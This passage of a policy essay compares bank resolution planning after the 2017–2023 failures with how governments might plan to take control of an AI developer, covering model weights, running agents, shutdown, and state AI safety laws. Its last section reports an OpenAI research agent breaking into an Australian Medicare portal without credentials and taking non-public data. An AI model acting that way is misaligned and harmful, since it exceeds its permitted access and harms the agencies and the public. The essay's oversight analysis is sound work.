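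Parts of the bridge-bank process worked well. The FDIC's complex-bank and receiverships divisions had agreed on template documents with advice from its lawyers, and the agency worked with the office that charters national banks to set up both bridge banks quickly. It had a process for finding executives and brought in two outside chief executives. It had also designed retention pay packages, which it offered to thousands of employees. These employees were especially valuable because the FDIC had not closed 15 significant gaps it had identified in its technology for resolving very large banks, and it ran the bridge banks largely on the failed banks' own systems.

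### Four European failures

Banco Popular was the first bank that the Single Resolution Board resolved. The Board had planned a bail-in, but by June 2017 the bank was running out of cash. A bail-in converts bonds into shares, which improves a bank's capital but does not give it cash to pay depositors. *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, a law article on American and European planning, notes that the bank had tried to raise cash in the markets but could not get enough. The Board wiped out the shareholders and the holders of the riskiest bonds, and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. It had used part of the bail-in procedure, but to carry out a sale, which was not the plan's preferred strategy. The Board released a public version of the plan only afterwards, so nobody outside had been able to point out that a bail-in would not stop a run.

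The article also describes how the Board similarly changed its mind about Veneto Banca, an Italian bank that failed the same month. In 2015 the Board thought ordinary insolvency was not a credible option for the bank because it might damage confidence and spread trouble to others. In 2017 it decided that resolution was not in the public interest and left the bank to Italian insolvency law. The Italian government then paid to support the bank's sale to Intesa.

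Sberbank Europe, the Austrian arm of Russia's largest bank, quickly lost deposits after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Board sold the bank's Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries to local banks and left the Austrian parent to be wound up under national law. The two subsidiaries could stay open because they were separate companies with local buyers, while the parent had no future as a Russian-owned bank in the European Union.

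Legal separation helped in Britain too. Silicon Valley Bank turned its British branch into a subsidiary in July 2022 and listed it among its important companies in the plan it filed that December. When the parent failed in March 2023, the Bank of England could deal with the subsidiary as a British company, without waiting for the FDIC to sell the American bank. It announced on Friday that it intended to put the subsidiary into a special insolvency procedure, which would have paid out insured deposits and wound up the rest. By Monday morning it had instead sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Many British technology companies kept their payroll money there, and the sale let them use all of it immediately.

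The Bank of England dropped its expected strategy within three days of announcing it, and the result was better for almost everyone involved. Authorities can sensibly abandon a plan when a better option appears. The announcement may have helped by giving possible buyers a deadline, though this is a guess.

Credit Suisse is the most important European case because it was one of the world's largest banks, the kind that governments had developed bail-in for. FINMA had prepared a bail-in, but over the weekend of 18 and 19 March the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, with liquidity from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses.

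Swiss officials said they feared a bail-in would make the panic worse. Nobody had tried one on a bank of this size, and American banks had been failing for a week. Bondholders at other banks might have concluded they would be the next to take losses. A takeover also gave customers a familiar and healthy bank to deal with on Monday, while a bail-in would have left them with Credit Suisse under new ownership.

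Converting bonds held by American investors would also have raised a legal problem, because it meant giving them new shares, and American law normally requires a company to register new securities or qualify for an exemption. Hill cites the Financial Stability Board's review of the 2023 failures, in which staff at the American securities regulator said that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges. The plan counts on the bonds to absorb losses, so uncertainty about whether an authority can convert some of them could put the whole strategy in doubt. The Board still concluded that the prepared resolution had been a workable alternative to the takeover.

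Neither FINMA nor the bank could have solved this by drafting a better plan on its own, so this part of the plan would have remained unfinished whichever of them wrote it. The solution required an answer from a foreign regulator, and a failing bank's last weekend is a poor time to ask for one. Hill reports that an international group led by the FDIC is now working on the problem.

### Did it matter who wrote the plan?

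Who wrote the plan made no visible difference to whether the authorities followed its strategy. The Single Resolution Board, the Bank of England and FINMA all departed from what they had prepared or announced, as did the FDIC with Signature. SVB's managers came closer to describing what happened, but only because they had offered several broad options. The full plans that SVB and First Republic filed are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare every step with what happened.

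The strategies fared badly partly because planners could not make the authorities' choice for them in advance. A bank or an authority can decide years ahead that a sale would be best, but whether a sale is possible depends on who wants to buy the bank the weekend it fails. Hill made a similar argument in 2023. He thought the FDIC and the buyers would decide how to resolve a regional bank, so he doubted the value of making banks write detailed scenarios for failures that would probably never happen. He put more weight on a bank's ability to immediately produce its data and an up-to-date list of key employees, because no plan could answer every question.

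Preparation was useful even when the strategy changed. The FDIC's legal templates would have helped with any bridge bank, whoever bought it. The Bank of England had expected an insolvency but made a sale, and having a separate British subsidiary was useful for both. The Single Resolution Board had planned to use its power to cancel shares and bonds in a bail-in, and it used the same power to make a sale possible.

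The missing preparations show more clearly how it matters who writes the plan. SVB had failed to provide a list of potential buyers and could not quickly fill a data room. The FDIC had not trained enough people, settled its divisions' responsibilities or arranged cheap funding. Neither could easily have done the other's neglected work. SVB is only one bank, and its managers were writing their first plan, so the pattern might be less clear at a bank that had filed plans for years.

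Signature failed two days after SVB without having filed a plan, and the FDIC found a buyer for its deposits in half the time it needed for SVB. The comparison is rough, because Signature was about half SVB's size, its buyer took only some of the loans, and the FDIC staff who had to sell SVB had barely seen SVB's plan. The faster sale therefore doesn't show that bank-written plans are useless, but it does suggest that filing one achieves little unless somebody at the authority reads it, questions the bank about it and passes it to the people who will do the work.

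A plan drafted by a bank can also contain a strategy chosen largely by an authority. *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, which examines the public plans that the eight largest American banking groups filed from 2015 to 2017, argues that the banks may have chosen single point of entry because they thought their regulators preferred it, even where it was not the most effective strategy. For IDI plans, the FDIC itself asked banks to analyse certain strategies, such as selling a bank in pieces to several buyers. This influence makes it harder to compare the two systems by who filed the plans.

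Seven failures are too few to separate the effect of who wrote the plan from the other differences between them. The banks varied in size, the authorities had different legal powers, and four of the failures happened in the same ten days, when officials were reacting to each other's decisions. There is no group of similar banks that failed without plans. All seven also failed in a run on deposits, so they provide little evidence about a bank that loses money slowly and has time to follow a timetable.

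The cases also leave out any bank that avoided failure because planning had made it simpler or better funded. None of them tested a Title I plan as Congress intended, with a large American group going through bankruptcy under a strategy its own managers had written.

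## Dividing the work between bank and authority

Banks and authorities can each do preparatory work that the other could not easily do. Britain, Switzerland and the United States all split the work, and the FDIC is now changing how it does so.

### Britain: the authority plans, the bank reports on itself

The Bank of England writes the resolution plan for a major British bank and chooses the strategy. Under its 2019 Resolvability Assessment Framework, the commercial bank must assess whether it could carry out its part of the plan, and must publish its conclusion.

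Under the framework, a bank must have enough money and loss-absorbing debt, be able to keep operating while the authorities restructure it, and be able to coordinate its staff and communicate with the authorities and the markets. When the framework began, it covered banks with at least £50 billion in retail deposits. Each sends a detailed report to the regulators and publishes a summary, and the Bank of England publishes its own assessment of each bank.

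The Bank of England published its first assessments in June 2022, covering eight firms, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest. It concluded that a major British bank could enter resolution safely, staying open while its shareholders and investors took the first losses. It also found shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. In British usage, a shortcoming is a problem that could needlessly complicate a resolution, which is not quite what the word means in a Title I review. The second round, in August 2024, concentrated on financial resources. The Bank of England reached the same general conclusion and said the banks had made progress, though it still wanted improvements from some.

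Publishing both documents makes it harder for a bank to exaggerate, because a reader can compare its summary with the regulator's verdict. But the verdicts are still forecasts, and none of the eight banks has failed since to test them. Silicon Valley Bank UK did fail, but it was far too small for the framework to cover. The Bank of England is also judging whether banks are ready for a plan that it wrote, which gives it some reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

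### Switzerland: one plan for the country, another for the group

Swiss law divides the work by function. The bank's emergency plan must show that its important Swiss business, mainly deposits, loans and payments, could continue without interruption if the rest of the group failed, while FINMA plans for the whole group.

The bank has to prove that its emergency plan would work, and if it can't, FINMA can order it to reorganise. Switzerland's two largest banks moved their Swiss business into separate subsidiaries, UBS in 2015 and Credit Suisse in 2016. It makes sense to have the bank carry out this separation, since its managers know which systems the Swiss business shares with the rest of the group, and it is possible to check whether the resulting company can operate alone.

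FINMA judged in early 2020 that Credit Suisse could carry out its emergency plan. The plan's quality is still unknown, because UBS took over the whole group three years later and the plan was never used. Dividing the work also creates a coordination problem, since the two plans would have to work on the same weekend and a change to one, such as selling a company that provides services to the Swiss subsidiary, could stop the other from working.

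### The FDIC's plan for a Title II takeover

A large American group's Title I plan covers only bankruptcy, so the FDIC must plan separately for taking over the parent company under Title II. In its 2024 paper, *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act*, the FDIC says it expects a single point of entry strategy to suit a wide range of failures. Under this strategy, it would take over the parent and use the group's own resources to restore the capital of the bank underneath, which would stay open. While the group prepared for bankruptcy, the FDIC would monitor it more closely and prepare for a Title II takeover.

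The FDIC writes this strategy but draws much of it from the group's own plans. Before a failure, the FDIC would analyze what to sell or wind down, and "the starting point" would be the options in the group's recovery and Title I plans, according to the paper as quoted by the Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the eight largest groups. The FDIC also expects to rely more on the group's existing staff, premises and computer systems than on its own.

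So an authority can also use the bank's plan as a source of information for its own plan, which seems better than following the bank's plan step by step. The FDIC can take the bank's list of businesses that could be sold separately, along with the obstacles to selling them, and ignore the bank's optimism about how the markets would behave. But if the bank left out an option, the FDIC will miss it too, unless its own staff know the group well enough to notice.

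### What the FDIC asked for in 2024 and stopped asking for in 2025

After the bank failures of 2023, the FDIC made IDI plans more demanding. The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) required full plans from banks that size or larger and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

A full plan had to contain a failure scenario and a strategy for dealing with it. The strategy had to be a bridge bank unless the bank could justify something else. The bank also had to estimate what it and its parts would be worth in that scenario, and show that it could promptly set up a virtual data room. The FDIC's board argued that this would also help a troubled bank recover, according to RegReport's *Resolution plans will be required for banks with at least $100 billion* (2024). That is plausible, because a bank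 that can quickly show its books to buyers can also sell a business to raise money before it fails.

The FDIC could find a plan "not credible" if its strategy was flawed or if the bank had failed to support its claims with verifiable capabilities and data. The agency could then make the bank resubmit the plan. It could also require any covered bank to demonstrate a capability it had described.

The rule took effect in October 2024, and by April 2025 the FDIC, under new leadership, had waived much of it, including the requirements for a bridge bank, a failure scenario and a valuation of the whole bank. The agency kept the power to find a plan not credible, but said it would look mainly at quality and thoroughness, and that a filing that answered every question was unlikely to lead to adverse findings. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution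 Planning Rule* (2026), a law-firm memo, lists these changes.

Forvis Mazars' *FDIC Updates Resolution Planning Expectations for Large IDIs* (2026) reports that the FDIC decided to waive more of the valuation material because it had shown limited value when staff reviewed the 2025 plans, the first filed under the waivers. This is one of the few cases in which an authority has judged part of a plan by whether its own staff could use it. However, the FDIC's chairman had already criticised such material, and the agency had removed the scenario on which the valuations were supposed to rest.

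In December 2025 the FDIC also announced that in 2026 it would test how quickly banks could fill its data room. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) says the agency planned to test banks that filed full plans in 2025 or 2026. Before the 2023 failures, FDIC (2019) had suggested combining regular discussions with large banks on a few topics with periodic tests of what they could do.

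### The proposals of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board proposed a permanent rule. It would drop more than half of the required content and raise the asset threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion, exempting 16 of the 48 banks that now have to file, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The FDIC cites inflation as the reason for the higher threshold, but US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since the rule began in 2012, which alone would justify only about $75 billion. The three American banks that failed in 2023 all had more than $100 billion in assets, though Signature was only slightly over.

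The documents would be called "resolution submissions" instead of plans. Every covered bank would file one every three years, with no shorter updates in between, but it would have to notify the FDIC of a merger or a similarly large change.

| Subject | Rule of 2024 | Proposal of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and failure scenario | Required from banks above $100 billion | Dropped |
| Valuation of the bank and its parts | Required from banks above $100 billion | Dropped |
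| Separation from the parent | Describe the steps needed | Describe how the bank relies on its affiliates day to day |
| Outside services | Identify any that failure might interrupt | Identify contracts that let a provider stop, or change its terms, on failure |
| Key staff | List them and recommend how to keep them | List them, including those who also work for an affiliate |
| Computer systems | Inventory of the main systems | Adds a map of how the systems fit together |
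| Testing | The FDIC can require it | Dropped from this rule |
| FDIC's judgement | Whether the plan is credible | Whether the filing meets the requirements "in all material respects" |
| Public section | Required | Dropped |

The new questions cover what the FDIC would need to know on the Friday evening of a takeover. For instance, the bank would have to give its daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans. It would also have to say which key employees are on work permits it sponsors, because the FDIC needs to know before Monday whether someone such as the person who runs the payment system might have to leave.

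Some of the proposal's cuts seem less sensible. The bank's board would no longer have to approve the filing, so directors could stay ignorant of it, even though the main argument for making banks write plans is that their leaders learn from the work. The proposal would also drop the public section, which is the only part of these filings that outsiders can read, and doing so would save banks very little.

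The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the proposals do not appear to have become final by the end of November. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm round-up dated 27 November, covers more than a dozen regulatory changes, but its headings include neither a final filing rule nor a final rule on fees. This evidence is indirect, since the round-up could have left out a final rule.

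The FDIC has excused all covered banks from filing in 2027 under the present rule, and the first submissions under a new rule would be due no earlier than 270 days after it took effect. The agency may therefore receive no regular filings for a year or more. This gap is a real risk, because the agency's pause from 2018 to 2021 is why Signature had never filed a plan when it failed. But most large banks now have a recent filing that the FDIC can use.

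### What the discounts are worth

A companion proposal would restore some of the testing by offering a lower insurance fee to banks that volunteer for it. The fee is a rate multiplied by the bank's assessment base, roughly its total assets minus its tangible equity. The FDIC would cut the rate by 0.5 basis points (0.005 percentage points) for a large bank that passed a data room test, and by another 0.5 if the bank gave the agency temporary access to its data and systems.

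A bank with $220 billion in assets and $20 billion in tangible equity has a base of $200 billion. Each discount would save it $200 billion × 0.00005, or $10 million a year, so both would save it $20 million. A bank with a base of $30 billion would save $1.5 million a year from each discount, and one with a base of $3 trillion would save $150 million. The cost of organising a bank's records probably doesn't rise in proportion to its size, so the largest banks have the most to gain from taking part.

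To pass the data room test, the bank would have to supply a specified set of documents within 48 hours, complete enough for a bidder to examine the bank and make an offer. Supplying most of them would earn no credit. The FDIC would repeat the test every three years and give at least four weeks' notice. The time limit suits a bank that closes on a Friday and needs a buyer by Sunday night, although it leaves the buyer hardly any time to read the documents. The notice is harder to defend, because it gives the bank time to assemble much of the material by hand, while the FDIC had only one day of final preparation for Silicon Valley Bank. A surprise test would better show what the bank could do in a run.

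The data-access discount works in the opposite order. A bank would get it from the first quarter after opting in, but the FDIC expects to need four years to visit every bank that opts in, and would then return every seven years. The bank in the example could therefore save up to $40 million before the agency had looked at its systems, though it would have to repay the money if it later refused access. During the visit, the FDIC and the bank's technology suppliers would work out how to extract the general ledger and the core deposit and loan records. Hill says this would let the agency "quickly plug into the relevant systems upon failure", according to S&P Global.

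Hill justifies the discounts by saying that banks that earn them should cost the FDIC less when they fail. They probably will, but that hardly justifies the size of the discounts. Sullivan & Cromwell cite an FDIC estimate that large banks would pay about $3.4 billion a year less if all of them earned both discounts. Half of that, about $1.7 billion, would come from the discounts, and the rest from a general cut of one basis point. The FDIC first estimated its losses on the three American bank failures of 2023 at about $35 billion. If losses on that scale occurred once a decade, better data would have to prevent nearly half of them for the discounts to pay for themselves. This rough calculation suggests that the FDIC is mostly attaching conditions to a fee cut it could afford anyway. Its insurance fund is above the legal minimum, and the full discount would return large banks to the range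 of rates they paid before 2023.

Banks would like the lower deposit insurance assessment without having to meet the conditions. The American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to give every bank the two-basis-point reduction it had proposed for small banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FDIC deposit insurance assessment, resolution plan proposals* (2026).

Switzerland has tried a similar incentive. Until the end of 2022, a large Swiss bank could hold less loss-absorbing debt if it made its global group easier to resolve, and Credit Suisse earned part of this reduction before it collapsed. Switzerland has since replaced the reduction with surcharges for banks that leave obstacles to resolution in place. Credit Suisse's case shows that a regulator can reward a capability that nobody ends up using, though one bank's failure doesn't prove that such incentives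 are a bad idea.

### Why offer a discount instead of giving an order

Critics such as Gould have questioned whether Congress gave the FDIC power to require IDI plans. The agency's power to set fees according to risk is much clearer, and Sullivan & Cromwell think the FDIC moved the test into the fee system partly for that reason.

The weakness of a voluntary test is that the banks with the worst records have the most reason to refuse it. If the bank in the example would have to spend $100 million on its systems to pass, a discount of $10 million a year is a poor return, and under the proposal the FDIC could no longer order it to take the test. A refusal might be a sign of bad records, since a bank with good records would presumably take the discount. But a bank might also refuse because it worried about security, and the FDIC would have trouble knowing which reason applied.

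The Financial Services Forum gives reasonable grounds for that worry. It objects that the access would expose customers' personal details and trading data. It also points out that the banking agencies promised in July 2026 to minimise the sensitive information they collect. Some of the banks' contracts also allow them to disclose data when the law requires it, but not when they volunteer. An order would solve the contract problem, while a discount makes it worse. The Forum suggests that FDIC staff learn the systems at the banks, with the data staying in the building. This seems a good compromise for learning how the systems work, though it wouldn't show whether the FDIC could receive and process the data itself.

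The Forum argues more broadly that its members shouldn't have to file these submissions at all, because in single point of entry only the parent fails and the FDIC would never have to resolve the bank underneath. It also wants its members to get both discounts for the data rooms they already maintain under Title I, unless the regulators have found fault with them.

This would have the FDIC rely heavily on single point of entry, a strategy nobody has yet used on an American group. Authorities often abandoned their expected strategy in the failures of 2017 to 2023. If the parent had too little money to rescue the bank, the FDIC would need the information that the Forum considers unnecessary. The complaint about duplication is fairer, because much of the material is already in the Title I plans, though the proposal lets banks refer to those plans instead of repeating it.

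### Data or strategy

Hill defends the change by arguing that the FDIC needs facts it can use under any strategy, since every bidder will want to see the loans and deposits. The result of a data room test is also hard to fake, because the bank either supplies the documents in 48 hours or doesn't. Reviewers can argue indefinitely about whether a strategy is credible.

The reviewers may not have time for that argument either. When the FDIC proposed the stronger rule in 2023, bankregblog, in *Three Notes on the FDIC's IDI Resolution*, thought the agency was optimistic about how quickly it could review the filings and respond. The FDIC has lost staff since. A short filing is more useful than a long one if reviewers only have time to read the short one. Silicon Valley Bank's filing was still waiting for review when the bank failed.

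Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the 2024 rule and described the two "critical priorities" behind it as getting insured depositors their money quickly and limiting losses to the insurance fund. A data room helps with both, but it covers only the questions that someone has thought to include in its index.

Suppose a bank's parent owns the software that runs its branches and employs the people who maintain it. The bank could pass the data room test with perfect loan files, yet a buyer could sign on Sunday and find on Monday that it had no right to use the software. Under the 2024 rule, the bank had to work out how it would separate from its parent, and the FDIC could reject the plan if the answer was inadequate. Under the proposal, the bank would still have to describe how it relies on its affiliates, so the FDIC might spot the problem, but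 the bank would no longer have to explain how it would address it. Such a problem is plausible, given the FDIC's trouble understanding how Silicon Valley Bank was connected to its parent.

A strategy also gives the reviewer something to test. The agencies found a weakness in Citigroup's derivatives wind-down when they tested it under different conditions. A test of whether Citigroup could upload its derivatives contracts would have missed that weakness. Defenders of a credibility standard can fairly say that it lets the authority ask how a plan would work if conditions changed and insist on an answer. Under the proposal, the FDIC could ask clarifying questions about a filing but could not send it back or order the bank to fix anything.

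But the useful part of the Citigroup case was the exercise, whose conditions the agencies set, and that supports a narrower requirement than a written strategy from every bank. The FDIC could choose a scenario and ask the bank to show how it would separate from its parent or replace a lost supplier. It would learn more this way than from a scenario the bank had picked. For a regional bank whose failure will probably end in a sale, tested data and a few such exercises look more valuable than a written strategy. The proposal includes the data test as an option but gives up the power to require the exercises.

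It also leaves the FDIC with more to do. In November the agency proposed scrapping a 2016 rule under which banks with at least two million deposit accounts must be able to work out, within 24 hours of failing, which deposits are insured. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) says the FDIC's own systems would do the calculation instead. Yet the agency justifies the data-access discount by saying that it still has to build the infrastructure to receive a failed bank's data, and it expects the first round of visits to take four years. The two proposals may concern different systems, but it would be safer to keep the requirement on banks until the FDIC has shown that its own systems can read their records.

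The bank's strategy would disappear too, and someone would still have to plan what to do with the bank if it failed. Gould and Hill both say this is the FDIC's job, but the agency's own plans were unfinished or out of date in 2023. Neither proposal, as Sullivan & Cromwell describes them, sets a deadline for the FDIC to write better ones.

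## What AI developers and governments know, and what they have written

The FDIC now wants fewer strategies and more facts from banks. A government that wanted to take over an AI developer would need the same kind of facts. The developer has most of them, and few laws require it to hand any over.

### The facts a planner would need

The table adapts the contents of a bank's filing to an AI developer. The middle column is mostly inferred from how these companies work. The last column covers the state laws described below. Officials may know more than the column shows, from private conversations or classified work.

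| What a planner needs to know | Who knows it now | What developers must tell American states |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model weights are, including backups | The developer, and in part the cloud companies whose machines it rents | In general terms, how it protects its systems |
| Which models and agents are running, including those in training and testing | The developer, sometimes only after searching its logs | Summaries of the risks from its own use of its models |
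| Who can stop them, and how | The developer, though a data-centre operator can also switch machines off | Nothing specific |
| Which outside services depend on them | The customers, while the developer and its resellers each know a part | Nothing specific |
| Which employees are essential | The developer | A company contact, in New York |
| Who owns the company | The company and its investors | The owners of a privately held company, in New York |

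Officials who overlook one of a failed bank's office buildings can still find it later, but whoever has an overlooked copy of a model's weights can run the model somewhere else. A complete list of copies would have to include backups, the copies on machines that serve customers, and versions saved during training. A cloud company knows which machines a developer rents but may not know what is on them.

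The list of running systems would have to include agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by searching websites and running programs. A developer can start enormous numbers of them for training and testing, where no customer would notice if one misbehaved. The company's computers record what the agents do, but the records may go unread.

Stopping a model can mean cutting off its customers, halting a training run, or ending agents already running on other people's computers. Each may require different employees with different passwords. A data-centre operator could switch everything off without those employees, but this would also stop the service to customers.

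A government could learn a lot about who depends on a developer's model without the developer's help. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from a small firm, which gets its AI model through a cloud company. The hospital may not know which model it relies on, and the developer may never have heard of the hospital. An authority that started with the hospital and traced its suppliers would probably find the dependency sooner than one that started with the developer's list of accounts.

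The essential employees are those who can keep the service going, and an organisation chart may not show who they are. The FDIC needed such people to run its bridge banks in 2023 and paid them extra to stay. The staff of a healthy AI developer would have better alternatives, since a competitor could hire them the same week.

### Safety frameworks as self-written plans

AI developers write safety frameworks, which explain how they will judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what precautions they will take. Some companies wrote frameworks voluntarily, and three American states have since passed laws requiring them.

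California came first with SB 53, which requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that a large developer must summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any part outsiders played in them.

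New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

The laws differ more in their deadlines and in who does the checking. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives California's deadlines for reporting a serious incident, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares them with New York's shorter deadline.

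| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
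| Who enforces or checks | Attorney General | A new office in the same department, and the Attorney General | Independent auditors, once a year |

A safety framework has more in common with a bank's recovery plan than with a living will. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what an Illinois framework must cover: how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from using its own models internally. The developer is in charge throughout. A framework could cover all of these topics without naming any data centres or explaining how anyone else would run the company.

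Some other filings come closer to what a planner needs. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, and Illinois will collect similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Officials could learn from these summaries about dangerous systems that no customer has seen.

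A large developer has to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. Developers also pay a fee towards the cost of administering these filings, and this funding may help the new office avoid some of the staffing problems that the Single Resolution Board had.

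According to IRMI, an incident report in New York must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. This is enough to alert an official, who would then have to ask the developer for everything else.

New York's department has relevant experience from closing Signature Bank in 2023, though it handed the bank straight to the FDIC. The other two states send the reports to emergency agencies, which are used to acting quickly but not to running a company.

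### Who can reject a framework

American regulators can reject a bank's living will as not credible and eventually restrict the bank, but none of the three state laws appears to let an official reject a safety framework because it is weak. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's new office will enforce some of the duties and the state's Attorney General others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The office can also write rules, so it may later require more detail.

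Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first American law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from relying on documents that developers write to having outsiders verify them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the audits as compliance audits. If that is right, auditors will mainly check whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, and a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

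Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits safety audits of the models, which suggests a more demanding test. Nobody will know which description fits better until the audits begin in 2028. The same law protects employees who report safety concerns and gives them confidential ways to do so. Employees could then tell officials about problems that a company left out of its documents.

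Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement with the principles it examined. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The analysis compares a law's text with one set of principles, so it is not evidence about how developers behave. But its doubt about disclosure applies even more to takeover planning, because most of what a planner needs is too sensitive to publish. For example, publishing the location of a developer's model weights would help thieves.

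The European Union gives a public authority a larger role. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write a similar framework and give the European Commission's AI Office access to it. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, and it began requesting information from developers that month. Its power to request information resembles the Single Resolution Board's power to demand data from a bank, but the Commission uses it to check compliance with the Act. It would probably face a legal challenge if it used the information to plan a takeover.

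### A pledge that its author could withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether commitments a company writes for itself will last. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its models. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

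Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic could hold it in good faith. But it applies to almost any burdensome promise that one company makes alone, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge.

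A government could not safely base a takeover plan on this kind of promise. The developer is most likely to reconsider when the promise becomes burdensome, which is probably also when the government would be relying on it. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not remove its deficiencies in 2016 by rewriting the standard it had failed to meet.

The state laws change this a little. A developer that has to follow its published framework risks a penalty for ignoring a commitment still in it. But the developer can still change the text, and Illinois requires an update every year. The penalty also gives companies some reason to promise less. Anthropic's change is only one case, and it concerned the most demanding promise a developer can make, so less demanding commitments, such as keeping an up-to-date list of emergency contacts, may last longer.

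### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This shows how long an important fact can take to get from a developer to a government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

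OpenAI's internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

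| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
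| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its own agent had done, through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline could not have shortened that part of the delay, because the company had nothing to report yet. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 15 August, 26 days before it did. California's 15-day rule would have saved 14 days. Even the stricter rule would have removed less than a third of the 83-day delay.

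The incident might not have been reportable under those laws anyway. California defines a critical safety incident mostly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, while this agent read files on a statistics server. In Australia, the company alone decided whether to disclose, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to tell the government. It sent five paragraphs to an address for public tip-offs that Services Australia checked once a day, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays Guardian reporting. In the email, OpenAI said its model had identified a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server. This was accurate, but someone sorting messages could easily have taken it for a routine tip about faulty software. Altman's meeting with the deputy prime minister nine days earlier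 would have been a better opportunity.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had made a mistake. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report based on the BBC's, he said staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. His explanation is believable, and the same mistake would be a problem for a takeover planner, because the employee who first sees a warning sign may not know that a government would regard it as a reason to act.

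The government was also slow. Services Australia took about a day and a half to notice the email. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the two bodies best placed to understand it, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The FDIC had been similarly slow to pass Silicon Valley Bank's plan to the staff who needed it.

OpenAI seems to have improved since. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during testing, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a forbidden way. He credited the changes with letting OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that a developer can learn what its agents are doing much sooner if it builds tools to monitor them.

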